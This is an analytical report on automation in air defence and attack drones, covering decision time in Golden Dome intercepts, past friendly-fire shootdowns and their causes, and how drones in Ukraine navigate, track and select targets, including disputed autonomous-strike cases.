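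Staff who have weeks to write a firing rule in advance can consult pilots and lawyers, study airline routes and test the rule against recorded attacks, none of which an officer can do in 40 seconds. But they cannot know what will be in the sky when the rule is applied. For example, a rule written for an empty sea stays in force when a rescue helicopter arrives, unless someone remembers to change it.

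### Drones, gun turrets and AI

A person often has time to approve a shot at a single drone. A propeller-driven drone flying at 50 metres per second and a height of 100 metres would come over the horizon of a radar 20 metres high when it was about 60 kilometres away, nearly 20 minutes before it arrived. A very small drone would leave less time, because it reflects so little that a sensor might first notice it at 2 kilometres, or 40 seconds away at the same speed. Attacks by many drones at once are harder to handle, because drones are cheap enough to send in dozens and someone has to watch each one.

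An interceptor drone chases an attacking drone and rams it or explodes beside it. A radar or camera on the ground finds the attacker, and a pilot or a computer steers the interceptor towards it. Terminal guidance can take over for the last stretch, when the target crosses the camera picture too quickly for a pilot to follow by radio. The interceptor is semi-autonomous if the pilot has chosen the target, and autonomous if it selects the target itself from the drones in its camera's view. A person can still call the interceptor off as long as the radio link works and the design allows it.

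Turrets built to shoot down drones work on the same principle as Phalanx, but have smaller guns and often use a camera instead of a large radar. Image-recognition software finds the drone, and a computer aims ahead of it so that the bullets and the drone meet. The software can wait for an operator's approval or fire on its own. The people who install the turret must also decide in which directions it may not fire, because bullets that miss come down somewhere. In a town, those limits could matter as much as whether a person or the software decides to fire.

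Identification can be hard even when there is time. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, describe the January 2024 attack on Tower 22, an American base in Jordan. A hostile drone arrived as a friendly one was returning, nobody fired an interceptor, and three soldiers died. A system set to fire at any unidentified drone might have saved them, or it might have shot down the American drone. In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 nights in a row. Faster software would not have helped, because the base detected the drones but couldn't tell what they were there for, and no one had authority to act.

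Phalanx and the early versions of Patriot predate modern AI and compare measurements with conditions that engineers and crews have written down. The U.S. military now wants to add AI, mostly earlier in the engagement sequence, to combine data from many sensors and propose which weapon should engage which target. Defense One (2025) obtained slides from an industry briefing on Golden Dome, the planned U.S. missile shield, that included an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept". The AI would help connect a wider variety of radars and missile batteries. Major General Francisco Lozano, who ran the Army's missile programmes, wanted AI in fire control so that fewer soldiers could operate the defences, according to GovCon Wire (2025).

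When a written rule sets a speed limit, a crew can look it up and see that a track exceeded it. Software that has learned from examples to merge a dozen sensors into one track may give no comparable reason for its output, so even a person who approves every shot may not know what that output is based on. If the Army uses the software to cut crews, fewer people will be there to question it.

### Golden Dome and the burning engine

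President Trump ordered Golden Dome in January 2025. The most demanding part of the plan is a constellation of interceptors in low orbit that could hit a long-range missile during its boost phase, while its engine is still burning. An intercontinental missile takes about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston, according to *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by the American Physical Society. For 20 to 30 of those minutes its warhead coasts through space, and people have time to deliberate. But by then the missile may have released decoys, and the defence has to find the warhead among them. During the boost phase the target is a single large rocket with a bright exhaust.

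That phase is short. The study estimates that North Korea's solid-fuel Hwasong-18 missile burns for about 170 seconds. Detecting it by satellite would take 30 seconds, and calculating where to send an interceptor would take another 15, so the earliest possible shot comes 45 seconds after the missile's launch. The interceptor must hit the missile within about 165 seconds of its launch, or the missile will be fast enough to reach American cities. That leaves about 120 seconds for both the decision to fire and the interceptor's flight.

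Every second spent deciding therefore leaves the interceptor one second less to fly. If the decision takes 30 seconds, the interceptor has 90 seconds left and covers less distance. Each interceptor then guards a smaller area, so the constellation has to be denser, because the interceptors orbit the Earth and cannot stay above North Korea. The study estimates the size of this effect. The Hwasong-15, an older liquid-fuel missile, burns for 289 seconds.

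| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed with no time to decide | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 400 | 500 |
| 10 Hwasong-15 | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 Hwasong-18 | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Allowing half a minute to decide whether to fire at ten solid-fuel missiles requires 20,000 more interceptors, or about 670 for each second. The estimates favour the defence because they assume that every interceptor works, that the attacker uses no countermeasures, and that the shield does not cover Alaska or the northernmost cities.

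Lamb (2026), in *The "Golden Dome"*, argues that a system would usually need that half minute or more just to determine that the rocket is an intercontinental missile on course to attack, rather than a test or a satellite launch. He warns that so little time raises the risk of firing interceptors by mistake. Lamb also chaired the American Physical Society's study, so his figures are not an independent check on it.

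The Congressional Budget Office, which analyses the cost of policies for the U.S. Congress, estimated in May 2026 that 7,800 satellites could engage ten missiles launched at nearly the same time. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports that the office assumed a boost phase of three to five minutes. That is longer than the Hwasong-18's, which may explain much of the gap between the two estimates. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said the office's estimate did not reflect "what we're building".

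In August 2025 Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, said that command and control for Golden Dome would have to be fully autonomous and make decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the American and Canadian air-defence command, called for an automated network that responds in milliseconds (La Nación, 2026, *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*).

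Guetlein has allowed for more human control. He said in August 2026 that he wanted to let operators select the amount of automation, "from none to fully automated", and that they would move towards full automation as a fight sped up (Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*). In September, according to Gopalaswamy and Dant, he said the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime. American policy would allow either setting, since it does not require a person in the loop (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

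Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, ask who would change how automatic the system is, and on what evidence. An attacker who had learned what makes it more automatic could trigger that change deliberately. They suggest following the example of Israel's sirens, which can sound within seconds of a radar detection without anyone's approval, because officials wrote the rules in advance and have tested them in thousands of real launches. The comparison is limited because a false siren sends people to a shelter for a few minutes, while a false launch from orbit could destroy another country's rocket. It is also impossible to test the rules for firing in thousands of real intercontinental attacks.

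The problem may be some years away. Guetlein has said the first stage, due in 2028, will focus on limited attacks, and it could consist largely of existing ground-based defences, according to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*. The Space Force plans to demonstrate an interceptor in orbit by then, but Guetlein says he will decide on production only if it proves affordable.

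If he does go ahead, the size of the constellation will limit how long operators can wait for a person to approve a shot. By the American Physical Society's figures, 16,000 interceptors could counter ten solid-fuel missiles only if they fired almost automatically. Waiting 30 seconds for approval would require more than twice as many interceptors.

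## When air defences shot down the wrong aircraft

Air-defence crews have several times shot down airliners or aircraft from their own side after mistaking them for attackers. These shootings often come up in arguments about letting machines decide to fire, but in most of them a person made the decision. Sometimes the software had given that person wrong information, and sometimes the person misread information that was correct.

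### Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military jets also used. The ship's Aegis radar tracked the plane correctly. The plane was climbing at a normal speed for an airliner, and its transponder was sending a civilian code. The software displayed these readings, but the crew had to work out what the aircraft was.

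Crew members told the captain, Will Rogers, that the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter, and then that it was descending towards the ship. One operator had reported a military transponder code, which may have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Nobody answered the ship's radio warnings. Rogers decided to fire a little under four minutes after learning of a possible threat. The ship launched two missiles, and all 290 people on the airliner died.

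Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the U.S. military's inquiry, compared the crew's reports with the data Aegis had recorded, which showed the aircraft climbing throughout. He attributed the mistake largely to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack, which led them to fit new information to what they already believed. The display made the mistake harder to notice, because a sailor had to compare successive height readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or diving.

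### Two Patriot shootings, 2003

Early on 23 March 2003 a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's radar picked up an object coming straight towards it that did not send a coded reply to the battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) query.

Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's emissions. The criteria for that label covered many types of missile from around the world, according to the British inquiry summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

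The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, got no reply to their query and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. Both men in the Tornado died. The crew had about one minute to decide. *Lessons learned*, from the Australian Army website The Cove, says three minutes passed between the classification and the Tornado's destruction, but that includes the missile's flight. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. They had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

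The board found that the Tornado's IFF had a fault its crew didn't know about, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although loading them would not have helped if the power failure had disabled both forms.

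The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The board believed this might have made the codes harder to get. Without a direct link, the crew also lacked a wider picture of the sky, which might have helped them recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked without a direct link to headquarters, not that Patriot chose the target and fired without its crew.

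The Tornado had followed the published height and speed for returning aircraft, but the procedure did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries. Caplin (2004), the minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said the shootdown had no single cause.

On 2 April a Patriot shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18C Hornet and killed its pilot, FlightGlobal (2004) reports. This time the software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Similar errors also occurred outside the two shootings. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who spent part of the war with a Patriot battery, said its screens showed incoming missiles that "didn't exist at all" and labelled American aircraft as ballistic missiles (*PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004)).

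Automation came closest to firing without a human decision in the Hornet shooting. The misunderstood "ready" order that Hawley described let Patriot fire in automatic mode. Less is publicly known about this case than about the Tornado, and the public record does not show how long the crew had to recognise the mistake.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It found that IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and that a battery "can be very much alone" because data links between air-defence systems were weak. Patriot's largely automatic operating procedure suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on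 ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft.

Patriot's main job was to stop ballistic missiles, and its crews fired at all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Board counted eight as successful interceptions and the ninth as a probable success, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The Board still recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support this.

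### Ukraine International flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran was on alert for a counter-attack. Its radar detected a Ukraine International Airlines Boeing 737 that had taken off from the city's main airport. According to Iran's accident investigators, the unit had moved its mobile missile system and failed to realign it with north. The system's bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner leaving Tehran seemed to be approaching it.

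In Iran's account, the operator, rather than an automatic classifier, judged the aircraft to be a threat. He tried to report it to a command centre but could not get through. He fired without the required approval, then fired again about half a minute later. All 176 people on board died. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the force responsible, said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

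The evidence is weaker than in the British and American cases because the Iranian state was investigating its own forces. Canada, which lost dozens of citizens, had its own accident investigators review Iran's report. The investigators complained that it described the errors without properly explaining why they happened or why airliners were still flying that morning.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea while the Houthi movement in Yemen was attacking ships with drones and missiles. Early on 22 December, Navy jets were returning to the carrier after strikes on Yemen. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had reduced its main radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before it shot down a Navy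 F/A-18. A radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble with its radar.

Gettysburg's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had also been failing intermittently in several ways, sometimes showing out-of-date information. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and jets share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Two returning jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew did not know the IFF was faulty and believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

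They mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles, and the captain decided to fire. The first jet's two crew members saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. About a minute later the ship fired at the second jet. Its crew accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them. Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

The strike group's legal officer was the first in its command to notice a problem. He saw friendly tracks where the display had shown a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us". The officer on watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes afterwards. The missile fired at the second jet missed. If it had passed closer, even a quick order might not have saved the jet, because the two shots were only about a minute apart. But a quick order would have protected any other jets still in the air.

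The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Nearly Shot Down a Second Friendly Fighter Jet* says crews in the Red Sea have only seconds to decide whether to fire at a Houthi anti-ship missile. This is a general remark about such attacks, so Gettysburg's captain may have had more or less time. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to find the missing information, because the IFF and Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks.

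The Navy's investigators called the captain's decision "neither responsible nor prudent" and said action at several levels could have prevented it. They acknowledged that earlier decisions beyond his control had limited what he knew. Gettysburg had been with the carrier's group for only seven of the previous 45 days. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of joint training among the causes. Navy officers later told reporters that the problem with IFF data affected Aegis ships generally, and that the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the shooting.

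### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war against Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" in its statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). It did not name the weapon, and many people assumed it was a missile battery on the ground.

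People familiar with the matter later told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 of shooting down the three U.S. F-15Es (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). According to EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles*, a U.S. official told the Wall Street Journal that a single pilot had launched three missiles. TWZ could not confirm this in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* but thought it fitted the damage to one of the jets, while Janes called it uncorroborated. The friendly fire itself is better established. Valduga (2026) reports in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that Congressional Research Service data list all three jets as friendly-fire losses.

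If the reports about the F/A-18 are right, a pilot chose the targets and fired. His homing missiles would have steered themselves after launch. The sky was crowded with aircraft, missiles and drones. Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem*, which draws on the Journal, says investigators were checking whether the identification system had worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the F-15Es' routes and whether the two forces could communicate. Software on the ground or in the fighter may have labelled the jets as hostile, but none of the reports describes that, so the incident is not evidence against automatic fire.

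### What went wrong

The causes of the Kuwaiti incident are too uncertain to include in a comparison. The published findings on the other five cases divide roughly as follows.

| Aircraft | Who or what misidentified it | Missing identification signals | Poor links between units | Crew error | Rules too loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Crew | No, it sent a civilian code | Not a main cause | Misread correct data | Not a main cause |
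| RAF Tornado | Software | Faulty IFF, codes not loaded | No direct link to headquarters | Followed procedure but did not wait | Missile criteria and firing rules too broad |
| Navy F/A-18C, 2003 | Software | IFF unreliable across the force | Weak across the force | Ambiguous order to the launchers | Procedure largely automatic |
| Flight 752 | Operator | Not reported as a cause | No contact with command centre | System misaligned, fired without approval | No, the rules forbade the shot |
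| Navy F/A-18F, 2024 | Crew, with the jet shown as "unknown" | Faulty IFF | Link 16 degraded | Lost track of friendly jets | Not reported as a cause |

Better target-recognition software would have addressed only some of these failures. It might have distinguished the Tornado from a missile, but it could not have corrected the bearings near Tehran if it used the same misaligned radar. The crew of the Vincennes already had good enough data but needed help interpreting it.

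A missing IFF reply was dangerous partly because Patriot's software treated it as one of the signs of a missile. The other criteria therefore had to be strict enough to exclude a jet with broken IFF, and the British board found that they were not. Stricter criteria, like narrow Aegis rules, would miss some unusual missiles.

The failures were also connected. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no direct link to headquarters, which may have contributed to the missing IFF codes and left them without a wider picture of the airspace. A commander who thinks of IFF, a data link and an alert crew as three separate safeguards may overestimate their protection, since one fault can weaken all three.

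### Would a human veto have prevented them?

A person made the final decision to fire at Iran Air 655, the Tornado, flight 752 and both of Gettysburg's targets, so requiring human approval would not have changed those cases. An automatic rule to fire only at descending aircraft might even have stopped the Vincennes from firing at Iran Air 655, because Aegis data showed that the airliner was climbing. But an automatic rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft coming towards the ship might have killed the same people.

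The shooting down of the F/A-18C in 2003 is the clearest argument for a veto. If Patriot had needed a separate approval for each shot, the order to make the launchers ready would not have fired a missile. But to stop the shot, someone would still have had to notice that the track was false. The crew that shot down the Tornado faced a similar decision, with the aircraft wrongly labelled on the screen, and approved the attack.

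A veto from someone with other information would have been more useful. The Tornado's position and route were available elsewhere in the coalition, and an officer at the command centre near Tehran could have refused permission to fire at flight 752. In both cases, poor communications left the decision to the people who had the least information. There was a firm rule to hold fire when the link was down, which could have saved the airliner, but the operator broke it.

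Such a rule can also leave a battery defenceless against a real missile, especially when an enemy is jamming its radio. Commanders might accept that risk near a busy airport but not at the front. Much of Hawley's research is about a separate problem, how well operators monitor a machine over long shifts.

People can make the same mistake without automatic classification. In 1994, American F-15 pilots flying over northern Iraq mistook two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters by sight for Russian-made Hinds, though the two types look quite different, and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. NDU Press (2023) notes that the crew of a radar aircraft shared in the error, and that the Army might have prevented it by telling that crew about the flight.

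### Rare errors and many flights

The Defense Science Board explained why even a very reliable system could kill friendly aircrew in 2003. Coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights, and about 60 Patriot units were in the region. If every flight had passed every unit once, that would have been:

41,000 flights × 60 units = 2.46 million opportunities for a mistake

At an error rate of one in a million, the expected number of mistaken shootdowns would be about 2.5. The chance of at least one would be over 90%, assuming that each opportunity is independent. Patriots actually shot down two aircraft.

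The true error rate is unknown because most flights did not pass most batteries. If the average flight passed only six batteries, there were 246,000 opportunities for error, and two shootings would mean an error rate of one in 123,000. The opportunities were also not independent, because an aircraft with broken IFF is at greater risk than others from every battery it passes.

The same two shootings look much worse compared with the number of times Patriot fired. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the friendly-fire rate at 18% of engagements, which matches two aircraft among 11 targets, the other nine being Iraqi missiles. (The television programme 60 Minutes counted three friendly targets in 12, apparently by including an American F-16. That jet fired on a Patriot radar after the battery had targeted it, and nobody was hurt.) The risk per flight, which matters to a pilot, was tiny. But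 an officer looking at a track that the software labels hostile needs to know how often that label is wrong, and 18% is a large share.

Both figures can be true because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, misidentifying even a small share of friendly aircraft can produce nearly as many false targets as real ones. During a mass missile attack with few friendly aircraft in the air, the same software would be wrong much less often when it classified a track as hostile. This supports changing the mode to suit the situation, provided commanders know which situation they are in.

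Commanders can also reduce the number of opportunities to shoot down the wrong aircraft. If twice as many flights passed each battery, halving the error rate would leave the number of deaths unchanged. The Board recommended safe corridors so that returning aircraft stay away from batteries or fly where crews expect them.

### What the record leaves out

These cases do not show whether people or machines make more mistakes. More of them involve a human decision, but crews usually operate these systems in modes that require one, so people have had more chances to make mistakes. A fair comparison would need the number of friendly aircraft that each mode correctly left alone. Armed forces rarely publish those figures, and they often keep the details of successful interceptions secret too.

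Near misses are reported inconsistently. The public learned that Gettysburg had targeted a third jet only when the Navy released its investigation nearly a year later, with many of the conclusions withheld. In February 2024 a German warship fired at an American MQ-9 drone over the Red Sea, but its missiles failed to reach the target because of a radar malfunction, Business Insider reports. If the crew had recognised the drone just before firing, there would probably be no public record of the incident.

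A count of aircraft shot down by mistake also leaves out the people who die because a defence does not fire. On 1 March 2026, the day before the F-15Es went down, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. According to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), radar never detected the drone, and the soldiers had left their bunkers about 20 minutes earlier after an all-clear. Without a detection, neither automatic fire nor a human decision could have stopped it.

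## How drones find, follow and choose targets

A person or a computer has to pick out an attack drone's target from everything else on the ground, which may include farm vehicles, delivery vans and people on foot. In most drone attacks in Ukraine, a pilot does this. The pilot watches live video from the drone's camera and steers the drone by radio towards the target. Soldiers call it a first-person-view (FPV) drone because the pilot sees the view from its camera.

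Software can do some or all of this work. It can hold the drone's course, follow an object the pilot has marked, search an area for objects of a given type, or attack what it finds without human approval.

### Holding a course

Most drones find their position from satellite signals, which both armies in Ukraine jam. Without those signals, a drone's computer can estimate its position from its speed and heading, but small errors add up. If the heading is off by one degree, the drone will be about 700 metres off course after 40 kilometres.

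A camera can help correct the error. Before take-off, people load a route and pictures of the ground along it, and during the flight the computer compares the camera's view with those pictures. Some of Ukraine's long-range drones navigate this way on routes with more than 1,000 waypoints, according to Kateryna Bondar's 2025 CSIS paper *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The software doesn't choose targets at this stage, because people have already picked the refinery or airfield. A person also does most of the steering on the final approach of the Lyutyi, a drone that has hit many Russian refineries.

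The comparison fails when fog or darkness hides the ground, or snow changes how it looks. It can also be inaccurate when a small drone flies low, according to analysts from the British think tank RUSI in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* (2025). A laser that measures the rise and fall of the ground can provide a second check, though it has little to measure over flat country.

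### Following what the pilot has marked

Terminal guidance takes over once the pilot can see the target. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a camera and small computer for this, which cost $50 to $100 and fit the most common FPV drones. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck in the picture and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One algorithm follows the target from one video frame to the next, while another steers the drone. A neural network, a type of software that learns from examples, keeps redrawing the target's outline.

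The weapon is semi-autonomous because the pilot has selected the target. Another widely used system, the VGI-9, lets the pilot make small corrections during the final approach while the radio link works, and continues the attack if the link fails.

Software can follow an object without recognising what it is. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood. On its final approach, its guidance software follows a moving object that stands out from the background, but doesn't classify it. It could follow a school bus just as well as a tank, so the choice of target depends on what the pilot marked.

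The software can lose track of a target when dust or a building hides it. If a truck drives behind a barn and a different truck comes out, the software may follow the second one. It can also switch targets when two similar vehicles pass each other. A pilot with a working link might notice the mistake, but the drone may already be too close to correct its course.

The situation can also change after the pilot has marked the right target. A drone flying at 25 metres per second needs 40 seconds to reach a truck 1 kilometre away. In that time the truck could pull up beside a crowded bus stop.

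### Searching for targets and attacking without approval

Automatic target recognition finds objects that nobody has marked. The software first detects an object of interest in the camera image, then classifies it, for example as a person or a vehicle, and tracks it. The Ukrainian company ZIR System sells software that can identify infantry, cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks. Such systems once recognised targets from about 300 metres away. CSIS now puts the range at an average of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions.

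When the software only highlights possible targets, the pilot can reject a decoy or a civilian car if the picture is clear enough to recognise it.

Some targets are much easier to recognise than others. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that armoured vehicles and howitzers look unlike almost anything else near the front. But both armies move soldiers in civilian vehicles, which a drone would struggle to identify as military unless its camera caught uniformed soldiers getting in. Software can therefore classify a minivan correctly without being able to tell whether attacking it would be lawful.

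Attacking without approval requires little new technology, because the same recognition software can pass a target straight to terminal guidance. The Fourth Law hopes to combine the two so that a pilot only has to launch the drone and mark a point on a map. The drone would fly there, find a target, drop a bomb and return without using its radio. People would still choose the place and what the software looks for, but nobody would see the target before the attack. That means nobody could catch a mistake, such as the drone drifting off course and searching the wrong village.

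### How jamming moves the decision earlier

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a drone and its pilot use, which cuts off both the pilot's commands and the drone's video. Small Russian jammers protect roughly 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle or position. A drone flying at 25 metres per second crosses 300 metres in 12 seconds, so terminal guidance has to work without the pilot for only a short time.

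Larger jammers disrupt links over much wider areas, and hills can also block the signal. If the pilot loses the video 10 kilometres from the target, the pilot has not yet seen the target and cannot mark it. The drone can still fly to coordinates someone entered in advance, which works for a building but not for a moving truck. To attack the truck, the drone's software would have to find it. A person therefore has to make the last decision earlier when the jammed area is wider.

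An army can sometimes leave the choice of target to a pilot despite jamming. The VGI-9 can hold a drone's height, speed and direction through a jammed area so that the pilot can resume control on the other side. Some drones trail an optical fibre, which carries commands and video without radio. Bondar notes that the cable adds weight, leaves less room for explosives and limits how long the drone can fly.

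### Hit rates with and without terminal guidance

The best-known hit rates for Ukraine come from Bondar's CSIS interviews with soldiers and drone makers. The last column below shows the average number of drones needed for one successful attack, which is 1 divided by the hit rate.

| Who or what steers on the final approach | Attacks that succeed | Drones per success |
|---|---|---|
| Most FPV pilots | 10–15% | 7–10 |
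| Highly skilled FPV pilots | 30–50% | 2–3 |
| Software | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |

CSIS puts the improvement from terminal guidance at three to four times, but it is only about 1.4 to 2.7 times compared with highly skilled pilots. The guidance therefore helps inexperienced pilots most, and they can learn to use it in less than a day.

These figures are estimates from people with an interest in the answer. Drone makers benefit from a high reported hit rate for guided drones, and soldiers who want more of these drones may also overestimate it. Bondar used to advise Ukraine's government, according to Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. She reports that people from several military organisations and companies agreed on the figures, which makes them more credible, but these people may have been repeating the same estimate.

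The rates might also count different things. A pilot's failures can include drones that jamming brought down long before they reached the target. If the rate for guided drones covers only attacks in which the pilot managed to mark a target, that alone will make it look better. A fair trial would count every launch and test both methods against similar targets and jamming. It would also have to define a hit, because a drone with current guidance will probably strike a tank somewhere but may miss its weakest point.

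The equipment is cheap enough to be attractive even if the true hit rate is much lower. Suppose an FPV drone costs $500 and hits 15% of the time, so each hit costs about $3,300. Adding a $100 guidance module raises the drone's cost to $600, and the module pays for itself if the hit rate rises above 18%.

In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it contracted for that year. Bondar estimated that Ukraine's military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance (Breaking Defense, 2025). Every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya drone has basic AI functions, and Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one model, the Molniya-2, in September 2025 alone.

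Better guidance could also protect bystanders, since a drone that misses its target may explode somewhere else. The Ukrainian figures don't include who or what the failed drones hit, so they can't be used to test this.

### Harpy and Kargu-2

Investigators have to rule out several simpler explanations before they can establish that a drone selected its own target. A pilot may have steered it all the way or marked the target before the link failed, or someone may have entered the target's coordinates before launch. Wreckage without a radio is evidence against a pilot, and recognition software in the drone's memory shows what the drone could have done. But neither shows which settings people used for a particular attack.

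The radar-seeking Harpy is the least disputed example of a drone that chooses its own targets, because it can select a radar that its operator did not know about. A radar signal is much more distinctive than the outline of a vehicle, but it doesn't show who is standing next to the radar.

The Turkish Kargu-2 drone became famous after a 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya's civil war. According to Just Security, government forces used it against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data link between the drone and its operator. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes.

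The lack of a link to the operator does not settle the dispute, because a drone with terminal guidance can also finish an attack without one after its operator has marked the target. STM's statement does not settle it either, because it describes how the company intends customers to use the drone, and STM has a commercial reason to avoid blame. Recovered software or a record of the operator's commands would be better evidence, but Just Security cites neither.

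### Russia's V2U

Russia first used the V2U, a loitering munition, in combat in February 2025, as far as is publicly known. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, the HUR, examined captured examples and said the drone could use AI to search for and select targets. The captured drones also had a mobile-phone link that let a pilot fly them manually, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

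In May 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who works closely with the military, reported that seven V2U drones had attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk. He said they had apparently detected vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market, circled and then dived. Long War Journal suggests that if the drones did choose the targets, their software may have mistaken civilian targets for military ones. The Russians may also have set the software to attack civilian vehicles, because Ukrainian soldiers often use them. But pilots could still fly the V2U at the time, so they may have chosen the targets themselves.

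Later wreckage is stronger evidence of autonomy. Bondar reports that V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 had modems, but those recovered in October and November had no means of external communication. No pilot could have controlled the later drones by radio. The wreckage alone does not rule out that they flew to coordinates entered before launch, but they also carried a computer able to run recognition software, and Ukrainian soldiers had seen the drones behave as if they were selecting targets. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone.

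CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which Bondar co-wrote a few months later, sets a stricter standard: a drone must plan its own route and choose how to attack, as well as find its target. The report says that nobody has fielded this "true end-to-end" autonomy and that the V2U comes closest. The American definition requires only that a drone select and engage targets, so the V2U could meet it without meeting the CSIS standard.

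### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded at or near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had chosen its final target by itself. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. The drone was one of about six, none of which had a radio antenna or was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones. They said one computer's memory contained pictures of the terrain, as well as code that showed which kinds of target it had been trained to attack.

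A drone steered through an optical fibre would also be radio-silent and have no antenna, but its cable would probably have left traces. The code is stronger evidence, because a drone that only flew to fixed coordinates would not need code to recognise targets.

The public evidence about the fatal drone is weaker. Reporters photographed the computers inside two other drones, which had failed to explode, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed people. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its Jetson Orin module, but that module could be used just for navigation. Ukrainian officials also have a reason to portray Russian weapons as reckless.

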